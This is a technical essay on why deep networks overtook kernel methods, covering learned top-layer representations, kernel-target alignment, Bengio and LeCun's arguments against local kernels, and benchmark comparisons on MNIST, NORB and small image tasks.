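# Why Deep Networks Overtook Kernel Methods: Learned Representations Against Fixed Kernels

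## What a fixed kernel and a learned representation are

A kernel method is a machine-learning algorithm that compares a new input with each labelled example, using a similarity formula called a kernel, and combines the examples' labels according to the scores to make a prediction. A deep neural network instead passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers. Kernel methods led much of machine learning from the 1990s until about 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers began switching to deep networks. A common explanation is that a deep network learns the features its last layer uses, while the user of a kernel method picks the features in advance and then tunes only a few settings.

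That explanation needs exact terms, partly because the last layer of a deep network is itself a kernel method.

### Kernels and the methods that use them

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that takes two inputs and returns a number, which is usually larger when the inputs are more alike. The most familiar is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. A kernel must be symmetric, and the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). The n × n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the Gram matrix, K.

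The condition on the double sum guarantees that some feature map φ exists with k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). A feature map turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the kernel is the inner product of two inputs' lists. For inputs that are single numbers, (1 + xx')² multiplies out to 1 + 2xx' + x²x'², which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x', x'²). The kernel can be computed without listing the features, and the computation this saves grows quickly with the number of input coordinates. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of 100 input coordinates and the kernel (1 + x·x')⁵, which corresponds to about 10⁸ features but takes one inner product of 100-dimensional vectors to compute. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

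Kernel ridge regression is the plainest way to use a kernel. It looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the yᵢ are the training labels, ‖f‖ is the length of the smallest weight vector w that gives f(x) = w·φ(x), and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large functions. The answer is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y

where k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and the n training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. A finite formula comes out even when φ is infinite, for a simple reason. Any part of w at right angles to all the training features leaves the training predictions unchanged and only adds to the penalty, so the best w has no such part. Hence f(x) is a weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), with one coefficient per training example.

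The labels y appear only once in that formula, at the right-hand end, and K and k(x) depend only on the inputs. Such a kernel is fixed in the sense that we can calculate how much each training label will influence the prediction at x without knowing any of the labels.

Support vector machines use the same weighted sum for classification, with a loss that is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Many of the αᵢ are therefore exactly zero, and the examples with nonzero αᵢ are the support vectors. *Support Vector and Kernel Machines* (Cristianini, 2001) traces the method to work by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik in 1992.

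A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. If its mean is zero and the labels have noise of variance σ², its average prediction after seeing the data equals the kernel ridge prediction with nλ = σ². Kanagawa and colleagues credit this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970.

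Storing the Gram matrix K takes memory proportional to n², and solving the ridge equations directly takes time proportional to n³. Most of the later comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With its 50,000 training images, K has 2.5 billion entries and fills 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A million inputs would need 8 terabytes and roughly 10¹⁸ operations. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) still describes these computational demands as potentially prohibitive for large datasets. The usual way to reduce them is to pick a smaller number of training inputs, called inducing points, and give coefficients only to those. *Have ASkotch* (2024) instead presents a solver for the full problem. It beat the inducing-point method Falkon on a large sample of taxi data, where memory limited Falkon to 20,000 inducing points. The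 computational demands are therefore less limiting than people often suppose, but they were a more serious obstacle in 2012 and are a possible reason for abandoning kernels that has nothing to do with learned features.

### The last layer of a network is a kernel method

Take a network with N units in its last hidden layer. Feed it the n training inputs and stack the resulting features into an n × N matrix H. The final layer is linear, so the network's outputs are Hv for some weight vector v. Now freeze everything below that layer and fit v by least squares with a penalty c‖v‖². The solution is v = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + cI)⁻¹y, and for a new input with features h(x) the prediction is

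h(x)ᵀHᵀ (HHᵀ + cI)⁻¹ y.

This is kernel ridge regression with the kernel h(x)·h(x')/N, the Gram matrix K = HHᵀ/N, and nλ = c/N. The algebra is exact and requires no limit. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, derives the same matrix by placing a Gaussian prior of variance 1/N on each entry of v. Averaging over v then makes the outputs a Gaussian process with covariance HHᵀ/N plus noise.

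The lower layers do not have to be frozen. Suppose all the weights train together under any smooth loss, with a penalty λ‖v‖² on the last layer. When training reaches a stationary point, the derivative with respect to v is zero, so v is a weighted sum of the training features h(xᵢ), and the output is again Σᵢ αᵢ h(x)·h(xᵢ). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a technique that uses this decomposition to find the training examples behind a given prediction. Without the penalty, v can keep part of its random starting value, and *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) points out that the last-layer weights of a real network may not be a combination of training features at all.

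The two approaches share their final step but differ in where the Gram matrix K comes from. In a classical kernel method, a person specifies its formula. Mairal, in *On the Happy Marriage of Kernel Methods and Deep Learning*, describes the kernel approach as decoupling the learning of f from the representation of the data. In a network, gradient descent changes the lower weights to fit the labels, and those weights determine the top-layer representation H, which determines K. The labels therefore enter the prediction formula through K as well as through y. Representation learning, or feature learning, refers to the labels' influence through K. Since the last layer's predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, the representation can equivalently be described by HHᵀ/N.

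### What can be tuned

A Gaussian kernel has one hyperparameter, the bandwidth, and kernel ridge regression adds the penalty λ. The Matérn family, which includes the Gaussian kernel as a limiting case, also has a smoothness setting. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) varied these same kernel settings when comparing kernel methods with neural networks, so the list has hardly grown. Users choose the values by checking error on held-out data or, for Gaussian processes, by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training labels. Both procedures use the labels, so a "fixed" kernel does adapt to them, but only through one or two settings.

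By comparison, a plain fully connected network for CIFAR-10 takes 3,072 numbers as input, since each image is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. With three hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, the network has 5,256,202 weights and biases. The last layer has 10,250 of these, and the other 5.2 million all help to shape the Gram matrix. In Gaussian-process terms, Aitchison describes the lower-layer weights as kernel hyperparameters.

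The total number of fitted parameters is a poor guide to how much a method can change its kernel. Kernel ridge regression on CIFAR-10 fits 500,000 coefficients, one per training image per class, far more than the 10,250 in the network's last layer, but none of them can change the kernel. The 5.2 million also overstates the network's freedom, because many different weights give the same Gram matrix. Rotating the final features, for example, leaves HHᵀ unchanged. Even so, varying a single bandwidth only traces a curve through the space of possible Gram matrices, which has about 1.25 billion dimensions for 50,000 images.

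### How well a kernel suits the labels

Whether the extra freedom is worth anything depends on the labels. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed a way to score the match. For two classes labelled +1 and −1 they take the ideal Gram matrix to be yyᵀ, which has +1 wherever two examples share a class and −1 wherever they do not. The alignment of K is the cosine of the angle between K and yyᵀ, treating each matrix as one long vector:

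A = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the inputs are all 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional cube, with coordinates ±1, and the label is the first coordinate. The linear kernel is k(x, x') = x·x'. For d = 2 there are four corners, so the kernel matrix K has sixteen entries, of which four equal 2, four equal −2 and eight equal 0. If y is the vector of labels, the entrywise products of K and yyᵀ sum to 16. The Frobenius norms of K and yyᵀ are √32 and 4, so their alignment is 16/(4√32) ≈ 0.71.

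For general d, K is the sum of d mutually orthogonal matrices of equal length, one per coordinate. The matrix for the first coordinate is yyᵀ, so the alignment is 1/√d, which is 0.71 for d = 2 and 0.1 for d = 100. A kernel that uses only the first coordinate, k(x, x') = x₁x'₁, has yyᵀ as its Gram matrix, so its alignment is 1.

No choice of bandwidth can raise the Gaussian kernel's alignment with a single coordinate above 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The same limit applies to any kernel that treats all coordinates alike, because such a kernel has the same alignment with each coordinate. The coordinates are d mutually orthogonal labellings, and the squared alignments of any one kernel with such labellings add up to at most 1. For the Gaussian kernel with d = 100, the best bandwidth reaches only 0.06. A kernel fixed before seeing the labels can align well with a few possible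 targets or weakly with many, but a kernel that depends on the labels avoids this trade-off. One linear hidden layer is enough to produce such a kernel. With H = XW, where X holds the inputs and W the first-layer weights, the kernel becomes xᵀ(WWᵀ/N)x', and training can shrink the weights on every coordinate except the first.

A poorly aligned kernel needs more examples to learn the same task. In 100 dimensions, with 10 random corners as training data and almost no ridge penalty, the linear kernel's predictor puts a weight of about 0.1 on the first coordinate and spreads the rest over the other 99. It classifies about 63 per cent of new corners correctly, rising to about 84 per cent with 50 examples. The kernel on the first coordinate classifies every corner correctly after one example. But the linear kernel also makes no mistakes when trained on the whole cube, so low alignment alone does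 not mean that a kernel fails.

The score is also sensitive to constants that do not affect the difficulty of the task. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) considers points at (−1, 0) with label −1 and at (1, 0) with label +1, under the kernel x·x' + 1. When the classes are the same size, the original alignment is only 0.71, although the kernel separates them perfectly. Centring the features first, so that they average to zero, removes the constant and raises the score to 1. On the cube, the features of the linear kernel already average to zero, so both versions give the same score.

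Adapting a kernel to the labels can also cause overfitting. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted the components of a linear kernel's Gram matrix to raise its alignment on breast-cancer data. With half of the examples labelled, alignment on the unlabelled half rose from 0.084 to 0.181. With a fifth labelled, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest. More freedom in the Gram matrix is useful only if what the method learns from the training labels carries over to new data. That is harder than the cube example suggests, because there a single coordinate explains everything.

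### The argument and its five claims

*A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest short statement of the argument. It argues that deep networks eclipsed kernel methods because "depth gives NNs the flexibility to learn a good top-layer representation", whereas a standard kernel has a few tunable hyperparameters and is far less flexible. The introduction, citing Aitchison, uses this to motivate deep kernel machines, which are layered kernel methods that learn their Gram matrices. The argument is more a premise of the paper than a finding, and its two sentences contain at least five claims.

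1. Classical kernels barely adapt to the labels. For a Gaussian kernel with one bandwidth this is true almost by definition. It is less obviously true of kernel methods in general. A Gaussian kernel with a separate length-scale for each coordinate can solve the cube, by letting 99 length-scales grow until those coordinates stop mattering, and Cristianini and colleagues were already fitting whole Gram matrices to labels. What has to be established is how far kernel methods adapted in practice, and whether it helped.

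2. Networks adapt their top-layer Gram matrix to the labels. Researchers can measure this directly, by computing HHᵀ/N before and after training. Aitchison did so for a ResNet, a standard deep image network, on CIFAR-10 and found the trained representation very close to the matrix of label inner products. A network whose weights hardly moved in training, and which still predicted well, would be a counterexample.

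3. This adaptation causes the accuracy gap. Most of the argument's weight rests here, and a Gram matrix that resembles the labels is not enough to show it, since any network that fits its training data well is likely to end up with one. Deep image networks also differ from Gaussian kernels in their built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels, in the amount of data they can handle and in how people train them. A fair test holds all of that constant and switches only the adaptation on or off.

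4. Depth is what makes the adaptation possible. The cube already counts against a strict reading, because one linear hidden layer can learn the right kernel there. A weaker version could still hold, in which many layers reach useful representations of images or text that one layer cannot reach at any reasonable size. A shallow method that learned its features and matched deep networks on such data would tell against even that.

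5. The accuracy gap is why the field switched. This is a claim about history, and it could be false even if the other four were true. Researchers might have left kernels because of the n² memory and n³ time, or because graphics processors and shared software made networks cheap to train. The evidence to look for is what people said when they changed methods, and whether they changed first on the problems where kernels were less accurate or on those where kernels were too slow.

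## 1992 to 2009: why kernel methods led, and the first arguments against them

### A training problem with one answer

Researchers who took up support vector machines (SVMs) in the 1990s got a training problem with a single best answer. For labels of +1 and −1, the method chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), with f(x) = w·φ(x) + b.

The sum adds a penalty for every example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Reducing ½‖w‖² widens the margin, the gap between the two classes, and C sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms are convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible. This isn't guaranteed for a network with a hidden layer, because its output multiplies the weights of one layer by a function of the weights below. Different random starting weights can lead to different networks,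 some much worse than others.

In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) wrote that until very recently, networks with many layers had often performed no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and frequently worse. The main exception was the convolutional network, which LeCun had developed for images.

SVMs also came with theoretical bounds on the error for new data. These bounds depend on the margin and not on the number of features, which reassured people who were fitting functions with infinitely many features. SVMs also had little to tune. A Gaussian SVM needs only a bandwidth and a value of C, and the user can try a grid of both, while the designer of a network has to choose the number of layers, their widths, the step size and the length of training.

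Gaussian processes appealed for similar reasons. A full Bayesian treatment of a network averages over all its possible weights, and the sampling methods for doing so were slow. Barber and Williams, in *Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Classification via Hybrid Monte Carlo*, replaced most of the sampling with an analytic approximation, which left only a few hyperparameters to sample. However, the matrix computations restricted Gaussian processes to small datasets. Neal (1998), in *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, put the practical limit at about a thousand cases.

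Most of these attractions concern convenience and guarantees, not accuracy. If researchers adopted kernels for these reasons, they could also have left them for similar ones, so accuracy alone may not explain the later switch.

### Handwritten digits

Kernel methods were accurate too. The standard test was MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, scaled to the same size and centred. In comparisons from 1998, an ordinary SVM misclassified 1.4 per cent of the test digits. Fully connected networks misclassified about 4.6 per cent with one hidden layer and about 3 per cent with two. The SVM made less than half as many errors as either kind of network, even though only the networks learned their features from the labels.

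The convolutional network LeNet-5 did better than either, with an error rate of 0.95 per cent, but its design included knowledge about images. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, and a pooling layer then averages neighbouring values. If a digit moves, its features move with it, and small movements make little difference to the later layers. An SVM with a Gaussian or polynomial kernel has no such knowledge built in, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its predictions.

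A user could give an SVM some of that knowledge by training it once, making shifted copies of the support vectors, and training again with the copies included. By 1998 this "virtual" SVM had brought the error down to 0.8 per cent, the same as LeNet-5 reached when its training set included distorted digits. However, an ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to classify one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5, although a compressed version came much closer to LeNet-5's number.

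Bengio and LeCun collected later results and grouped the methods by the distortions added to the training set, which allows a fairer comparison. Affine distortions shift, scale or shear the digit. Elastic distortions bend it smoothly, much as another person's handwriting might.

| Training images | SVM | Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.70% |
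| With affine distortions | 0.80% | 1.10% | 0.60% |
| With elastic distortions | 0.67% | 0.70% | 0.40% |

The SVM does slightly better than the fully connected network in every row, though 0.1 percentage points is only ten test digits and the smaller differences could be due to chance. Adding elastic distortions halves the SVM's error. On this evidence, knowledge about images mattered more than whether a method learned its features.

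The one result favouring deep networks came in 2006, when Hinton and colleagues trained a deep belief network, in which each layer first learns to model its input without labels, and labelled training then adjusts all the layers together. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.95 per cent without using the layout of the pixels or distorted copies of the training images, against 1.40 per cent for the SVM on the same terms. MNIST is a favourable test for kernel methods in general, because every digit is centred and scaled, so comparing a new image with stored ones pixel by pixel already works well.

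### What infinite width removed

Some researchers moved from neural networks to Gaussian processes, partly because of a theorem about neural networks. In 1994 Radford Neal, then a doctoral student in Toronto, showed that a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit.

Given the hidden features H, the last layer's outputs are a Gaussian process with covariance HHᵀ/N, which is the kernel matrix. Each entry is an average, over the N hidden units, of the product of a unit's responses to two inputs. If the units' weights are independent random draws, this average converges to its expected value as N grows, so the kernel matrix depends only on the prior and the inputs. Observing the labels does not change it either, because each unit contributes so little to the output that the labels give almost no information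 about its weights.

In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams worked out the resulting kernels for two common types of hidden unit and remarked that infinite networks might be easier to compute with than finite ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits Neal's discovery with starting a move among machine-learning researchers from neural networks to Gaussian processes.

David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist who had done much of the early work on Bayesian neural networks, wondered what was lost in moving from networks to Gaussian processes. Networks had excited people in the 1980s because their hidden units might discover useful features in data. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) cites MacKay's 1998 discussion of this hope and contrasts it with Gaussian processes as "simple smoothing devices". It adds that in some uses of Gaussian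 processes, a person discovers the pattern and then writes it into the kernel. MacKay remarked in a later textbook that Gaussian processes will not learn hidden features, as *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports. Neal had made similar comments in 1996, and one of his remedies was to draw the output weights from a distribution with infinite variance, so that a few units stay important however wide the network is.

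MacKay's question is an early form of Yang and colleagues' argument, and it had a partial answer by 2000. In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, Winther generated data from a "teacher" network with one hidden layer, then compared a Bayesian network of the same shape with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Winther's calculation shows that the Gaussian process needs on the order of dˢ examples to learn features of order s (products of s of the d input coordinates), while the finite network needs only about as many examples as it has weights.

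In one simulation, the inputs had 30 coordinates and the teacher had five hidden units. The teacher therefore had 150 weights, while 30 coordinates have 4,060 third-order products and 142,506 fifth-order ones. The finite network and the Gaussian process performed almost identically up to about 377 examples, where the theory predicts a sudden change. Past that point, each hidden unit of the finite network lines up with a different hidden unit of the teacher, and the error drops. The Gaussian process has no such transition, and its predicted learning curve is the same however many hidden units the teacher has. In simulations this held nearly exactly even for a teacher with one hidden unit, so a simpler target does not help the Gaussian process learn.

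Winther's set-up favours the network, since the data came from a network of exactly the right size. The calculation shows how much feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed when a few hidden features explain the labels, but not whether photographs or speech are like that. Winther also used the calculation to explain why kernels did well on digit images. Fourth-order polynomial kernels worked with 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and under the theory that is enough only if the images behave as though they had about ten dimensions and not 400. Theorists returned to comparisons of this kind after 2017, with proofs that cover networks trained by gradient descent. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) returned to the infinite-width limit and extended Neal's result to networks with many layers.

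### Attempts to loosen the kernel

Kernel researchers did not treat the kernel as untouchable. The simplest change was to give each input coordinate its own length-scale:

k(x, x') = exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²/γⱼ²).

When γⱼ is very large, coordinate j stops affecting the kernel. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* describes how to estimate such hyperparameters from the training data, and calls this a form of automatic relevance determination because the fitted values show which inputs matter. Neal's 1998 paper presents estimating them as a way to discover high-level properties of the data.

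This is representation learning, and it is enough to solve the cube problem, but it fails when the useful direction is not one of the original axes. If the label depends only on x₁ − x₂, moving an input by (t, t) does not change the label, while moving it by (t, −t) may. Both moves add t²/γ₁² + t²/γ₂² to the sum in the exponent, so no choice of length-scales can make the kernel insensitive to the first move but sensitive to the second. The problem is severe for images. With one length-scale for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, training can reduce the influence of the blank border to zero, but it cannot produce a feature that detects a stroke anywhere in the image.

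Multiple kernel learning, which researchers developed from the early 2000s, starts from a list of M kernels and learns how much of each to use:

k(x, x') = Σₘ μₘ kₘ(x, x'), with every μₘ ≥ 0.

The list might contain Gaussian kernels of several bandwidths, or one kernel for colour and another for shape. In the usual version, a solver chooses the weights μₘ together with the SVM's coefficients, and the joint problem stays convex.

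For roughly a decade, combining kernels with weights learned from the labels brought only small gains. The obvious baseline gives every kernel the same weight, and *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* reports that this plain average had been hard to improve on. Its own method, which picks the weights by alignment with the labels, beat the average consistently, but typically by only one or two percentage points of classification error.

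The narrowness of this family of kernels explains that result better than the idea that adapting the kernel has little value. The feature map of a weighted sum of M kernels is their M feature lists placed end to end, with list m multiplied by √μₘ. Training can scale a whole list up or down, but it cannot alter any feature or change the relative weights of features within a list.

A single kernel's squared alignments with mutually orthogonal labellings sum to at most 1. With M kernels, if the user can choose the best weights separately for each labelling, the limit rises to M. For ten kernels and the 100 labellings given by the coordinates of a 100-dimensional cube, the average best squared alignment therefore cannot exceed 0.1, which corresponds to an alignment of about 0.32. The method works well if the user already suspects which labellings matter and includes the right kernels, but the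 user has then identified those labellings before training.

### Why a local kernel needs so many examples

By the mid-2000s a few researchers were arguing that kernel methods had a basic flaw. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux made the most careful version of this argument in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005). Their argument concerns local kernels, whose value is close to zero unless the two inputs are near each other. The Gaussian kernel is the main example.

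Statisticians already knew that methods of this kind perform poorly in high dimensions. For a wide class of kernel estimators, if n examples give a certain error in one dimension, the same error in d dimensions takes about n^((4+d)/5) examples. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, six dimensions take about 10,000 and sixteen take about 100 million. But if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, only the dimension of that surface matters. Bengio and colleagues wanted to show that these methods can still need many examples in that case, because the number needed also depends on how often the target function changes.

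Their argument starts with the form of the predictor. A Gaussian kernel machine computes

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/γ²),

a constant plus one Gaussian bump for each training example with a nonzero coefficient. Now follow f along any straight line. The squared distance from a point on the line to xᵢ is the squared distance along the line plus a constant, so each bump becomes a one-dimensional bump of the same width with a rescaled coefficient. One bump plus a constant can cross zero at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. A theorem of Schmitt from 2002 extends this to k bumps of equal width, which can cross zero at most 2k times.

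If an accurate classifier has to change its answer 2k times along some line, the Gaussian kernel machine needs at least k bumps, and therefore at least k training examples. Bengio and LeCun illustrate this with a wavy boundary that a straight line crosses 19 times. A sine function describes the whole boundary with a few numbers, but the kernel machine needs at least ten bumps, and more for every further wave, because nothing it learns about one wave helps with the next.

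They used parity as a high-dimensional example. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. The possible inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and neighboring corners always have opposite labels because changing any single bit flips the label. Bengio and colleagues prove that a Gaussian kernel machine with equal-width bumps centered on the corners needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ nonzero coefficients to classify every corner correctly, which is 512 for ten bits and 524,288 for twenty.

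The proof first leaves out the constant b and shows that every corner's coefficient must then have the same sign as its label. This is clear for one bit, where the two points have opposite labels. For more bits, the proof splits the cube into the half where the last bit is 0 and the half where it is 1, and pairs the corners that differ only in that bit. Suppose a pair has coefficients α and α', and the first corner is labelled +1. Within one half, a bump centred on a corner of the other half equals a bump centred on the paired corner, multiplied by a factor g between 0 and 1. The function restricted to each half must solve a smaller parity problem, so by induction α + gα' > 0 and α' + gα < 0, which together imply α > 0 and α' < 0. Hence all 2ᵈ coefficients are nonzero. Putting b back is equivalent to adding the same number to every coefficient, which can cancel coefficients of only one sign,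 so at least half of them remain nonzero.

This holds for every bandwidth. A wider Gaussian is less local, but it gives an almost straight boundary across the region containing the data, and such a boundary does not help with learning parity.

If the bumps may sit anywhere, not only on data points, d + 1 of them are enough to represent the same function, or 21 for twenty bits. A network with one hidden layer can do it with d hidden units. Unit i switches on when at least i of the bits are 1, and the output adds up the units with weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The total is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. In both cases the hidden features suit the task, whereas the kernel machine has to use the features its training examples supply.

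The theorem's proof depends on the kernel being local, so it does not cover all fixed kernels. If each bit is written as ±1, the product of all d bits can serve as a single feature, and the fixed kernel built from that feature learns parity from one example. Bengio and colleagues point out that parity would be easy for any method that prefers functions with short computer programs, and they present their result as a reason to look for non-local methods. The product kernel, however, works only because someone chose it knowing the answer, and it is useless for nearly every other labelling of the cube.

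Two more gaps separate the theorem from practice. The parity result requires getting every corner right, while a natural task may have an easier boundary that is nearly as accurate. The result also concerns what small networks can represent, without showing that training would find such a network.

### Template matchers

Two years later, Bengio and LeCun built a broader case on this result. In their chapter, they call kernel machines "little more than souped-up template matchers" and describe them as having two layers. The first layer compares the input with stored templates, which are the training examples, and the second adds up the scores. The labels affect only the second layer.

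To apply an SVM to a new problem, an expert usually designed good features or a special kernel, and a standard solver did the rest. Bengio and LeCun also objected to this strategy, which they called "defeatism". They conceded that it often gave quick results on one task, but argued that it would take an overwhelming amount of human work to cover everything an intelligent system needs to do.

Their examples show why templates suit images badly. A letter U shifted by a few pixels may share fewer pixels with the original U than an O in the original position does, so a template matcher needs a separate U for each position. Suppose a 5 × 5 pattern could be in any of 1,000 places in a million-pixel image. Finding it by comparing whole images takes 1,000 templates of a million pixels each, or a billion operations. Applying a 25-pixel detector at each place takes 25,000. If there are two patterns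 that can move independently, the templates must cover every combination of positions, which takes a trillion operations, compared with 50,000 for two sets of local detectors.

This comparison uses a network with only one layer of detectors, so it is not an argument for depth. Bengio and LeCun make that argument separately, from the theory of logic circuits. A tree of d − 1 two-input gates computes the parity of d bits in about log₂ d layers, while a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates needs a number of gates exponential in d. But two layers of threshold gates, which resemble the units of a network, avoid this exponential growth. Bengio and LeCun mention this circuit but count it as needing exponential precision, because they give it output weights that double from one gate to the next. Output weights that alternate between +1 and −1 also work. Parity is therefore weak evidence that networks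 need depth, though other functions do need it, and Bengio and LeCun cite theorems showing this for logic circuits.

The experiments used NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Each example is a pair of greyscale images from a stereo camera, and the toys appear from many angles under different lighting. Half of the toys were for training and half for testing. In the easier version, each toy sits in the middle of a plain background. The harder version varies the toy's position, size, brightness and contrast, puts it on a cluttered background with other objects near the edges, and adds a sixth category for images with no toy. It has 291,600 training pairs.

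Bengio and LeCun tested a Gaussian SVM, a convolutional network, and a hybrid of the two. For the hybrid, they trained the network, removed its last layer, and trained a Gaussian SVM on the features that had fed into that layer.

| | Gaussian SVM on pixels | Convolutional network | Gaussian SVM on the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 11.6% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Cluttered background | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

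The gap on cluttered images is far larger than any on MNIST. The template account predicts this, because most of the pixels belong to the background and dominate the distance between two images. The SVM also took nearly twice as long to train on the cluttered set as the network took to reach its best result.

The hybrid is the most informative of the three for the argument about representations because its final step is the same type of kernel machine that failed on the pixels, with the bandwidth and penalty retuned. Replacing the pixels with the network's features cut the error from 43.3 to 5.9 per cent, so a Gaussian kernel evidently worked well as the last stage. Bengio and LeCun make the same point, and describe learning the features fed to an SVM as a way to learn the kernel.

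Even so, the experiment changes two things at once. The network learned its features from labels, and it used convolutional layers, which are designed to handle shifted objects well. The chapter does not report results for a convolutional network with random, untrained filters or for a fixed kernel that compares small image patches, either of which would have helped to separate the two effects. The MNIST table gives some reason for caution, since most of the benefit there came with convolution and distorted copies.

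Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that their mathematical results are limited in scope and mostly concern Gaussian or other local kernels. Their case against non-local kernels rests on experience. They report that polynomial kernels tend to generalise poorly away from the data, and that they knew of no kernel that handled combinations of parts efficiently. This was a fair account of the field in 2007, but neither it nor the theorems show that no fixed kernel could do the job.

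### A deep kernel with nothing to train

If depth was what SVMs lacked, one response was to build a deep kernel. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), did so with a return to infinitely wide networks. They considered a layer of units that each compute max(0, w·x)ⁿ, or a simple on-off step when n is 0, with random Gaussian weights w. For n = 1 this is the rectified linear unit that later became standard in deep networks. As the number of units grows, the inner product of two inputs' features approaches, up to a constant factor, the arc-cosine kernel

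kₙ(x, x') = (1/π) ‖x‖ⁿ ‖x'‖ⁿ Jₙ(θ)

where θ is the angle between x and x'. The first three angular functions are

- J₀(θ) = π − θ
- J₁(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ
- J₂(θ) = 3 sin θ cos θ + (π − θ)(1 + 2 cos²θ).

The formula needs only the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and inner products supply both. That makes it possible to stack layers without ever writing down their features. If k⁽ˡ⁾ is the kernel after l layers, the angle between two inputs' features at that layer satisfies

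cos θ⁽ˡ⁾ = k⁽ˡ⁾(x, x') / √(k⁽ˡ⁾(x, x) k⁽ˡ⁾(x', x'))

and the next layer's kernel is

k⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x') = (1/π) [k⁽ˡ⁾(x, x) k⁽ˡ⁾(x', x')]^(n/2) Jₙ(θ⁽ˡ⁾).

Two perpendicular inputs of length 1 have an inner product of 0. With n = 1, the kernel gives them a value of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. These values are the same for every pair of perpendicular unit inputs, whether or not the two examples belong to the same class.

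The arc-cosine kernel is deep, but its layers learn nothing. It is an average over all possible values of the layers' weights, so training has no weights to change, and the recursion that computes it doesn't use the labels. It is even more rigid than the Gaussian kernel because it has no bandwidth. The user still chooses the number of layers and the value of n, but there are no continuous parameters to tune, which Cho and Saul count as a practical advantage.

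They tested it on two sets of small images that other researchers had designed to show the advantages of deep networks. One task is to say whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, with patches of real images as a distraction. The other is to say whether a white region is convex. The ranges below cover one to six layers and three choices of n in the first layer.

| Test error | Arc-cosine SVM | Gaussian SVM | Deep belief network |
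|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 22.36–25.64% | 24.04% | 22.50% |
| Convex regions | 17.15–20.51% | 19.13% | 18.63% |

Many of the arc-cosine kernels beat the Gaussian SVM, and the deeper ones often beat the single-layer ones. The best of them also beat the deep belief network, narrowly on rectangles and by about 1.5 points on convex regions. Choosing the best of eighteen kernels by their test-set results exaggerates this lead a little. Still, a kernel with no learned features matched a deep network on problems where deep networks were supposed to do better, so some of the benefit of depth does not require training the layers.

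That did not carry over to problems with more classes. Cho and Saul report briefly that their arc-cosine SVMs "compared poorly to deep architectures" on versions of MNIST with added backgrounds, and suggest that the SVMs lacked a training stage that shared information across the classes. They had better results with a different method, the multilayer kernel machine. Each layer uses a kernel to extract features without the labels, then passes on only the features that carry the most information about the labels. A final stage learns a distance measure from the labels and classifies each image by its nearest neighbours.

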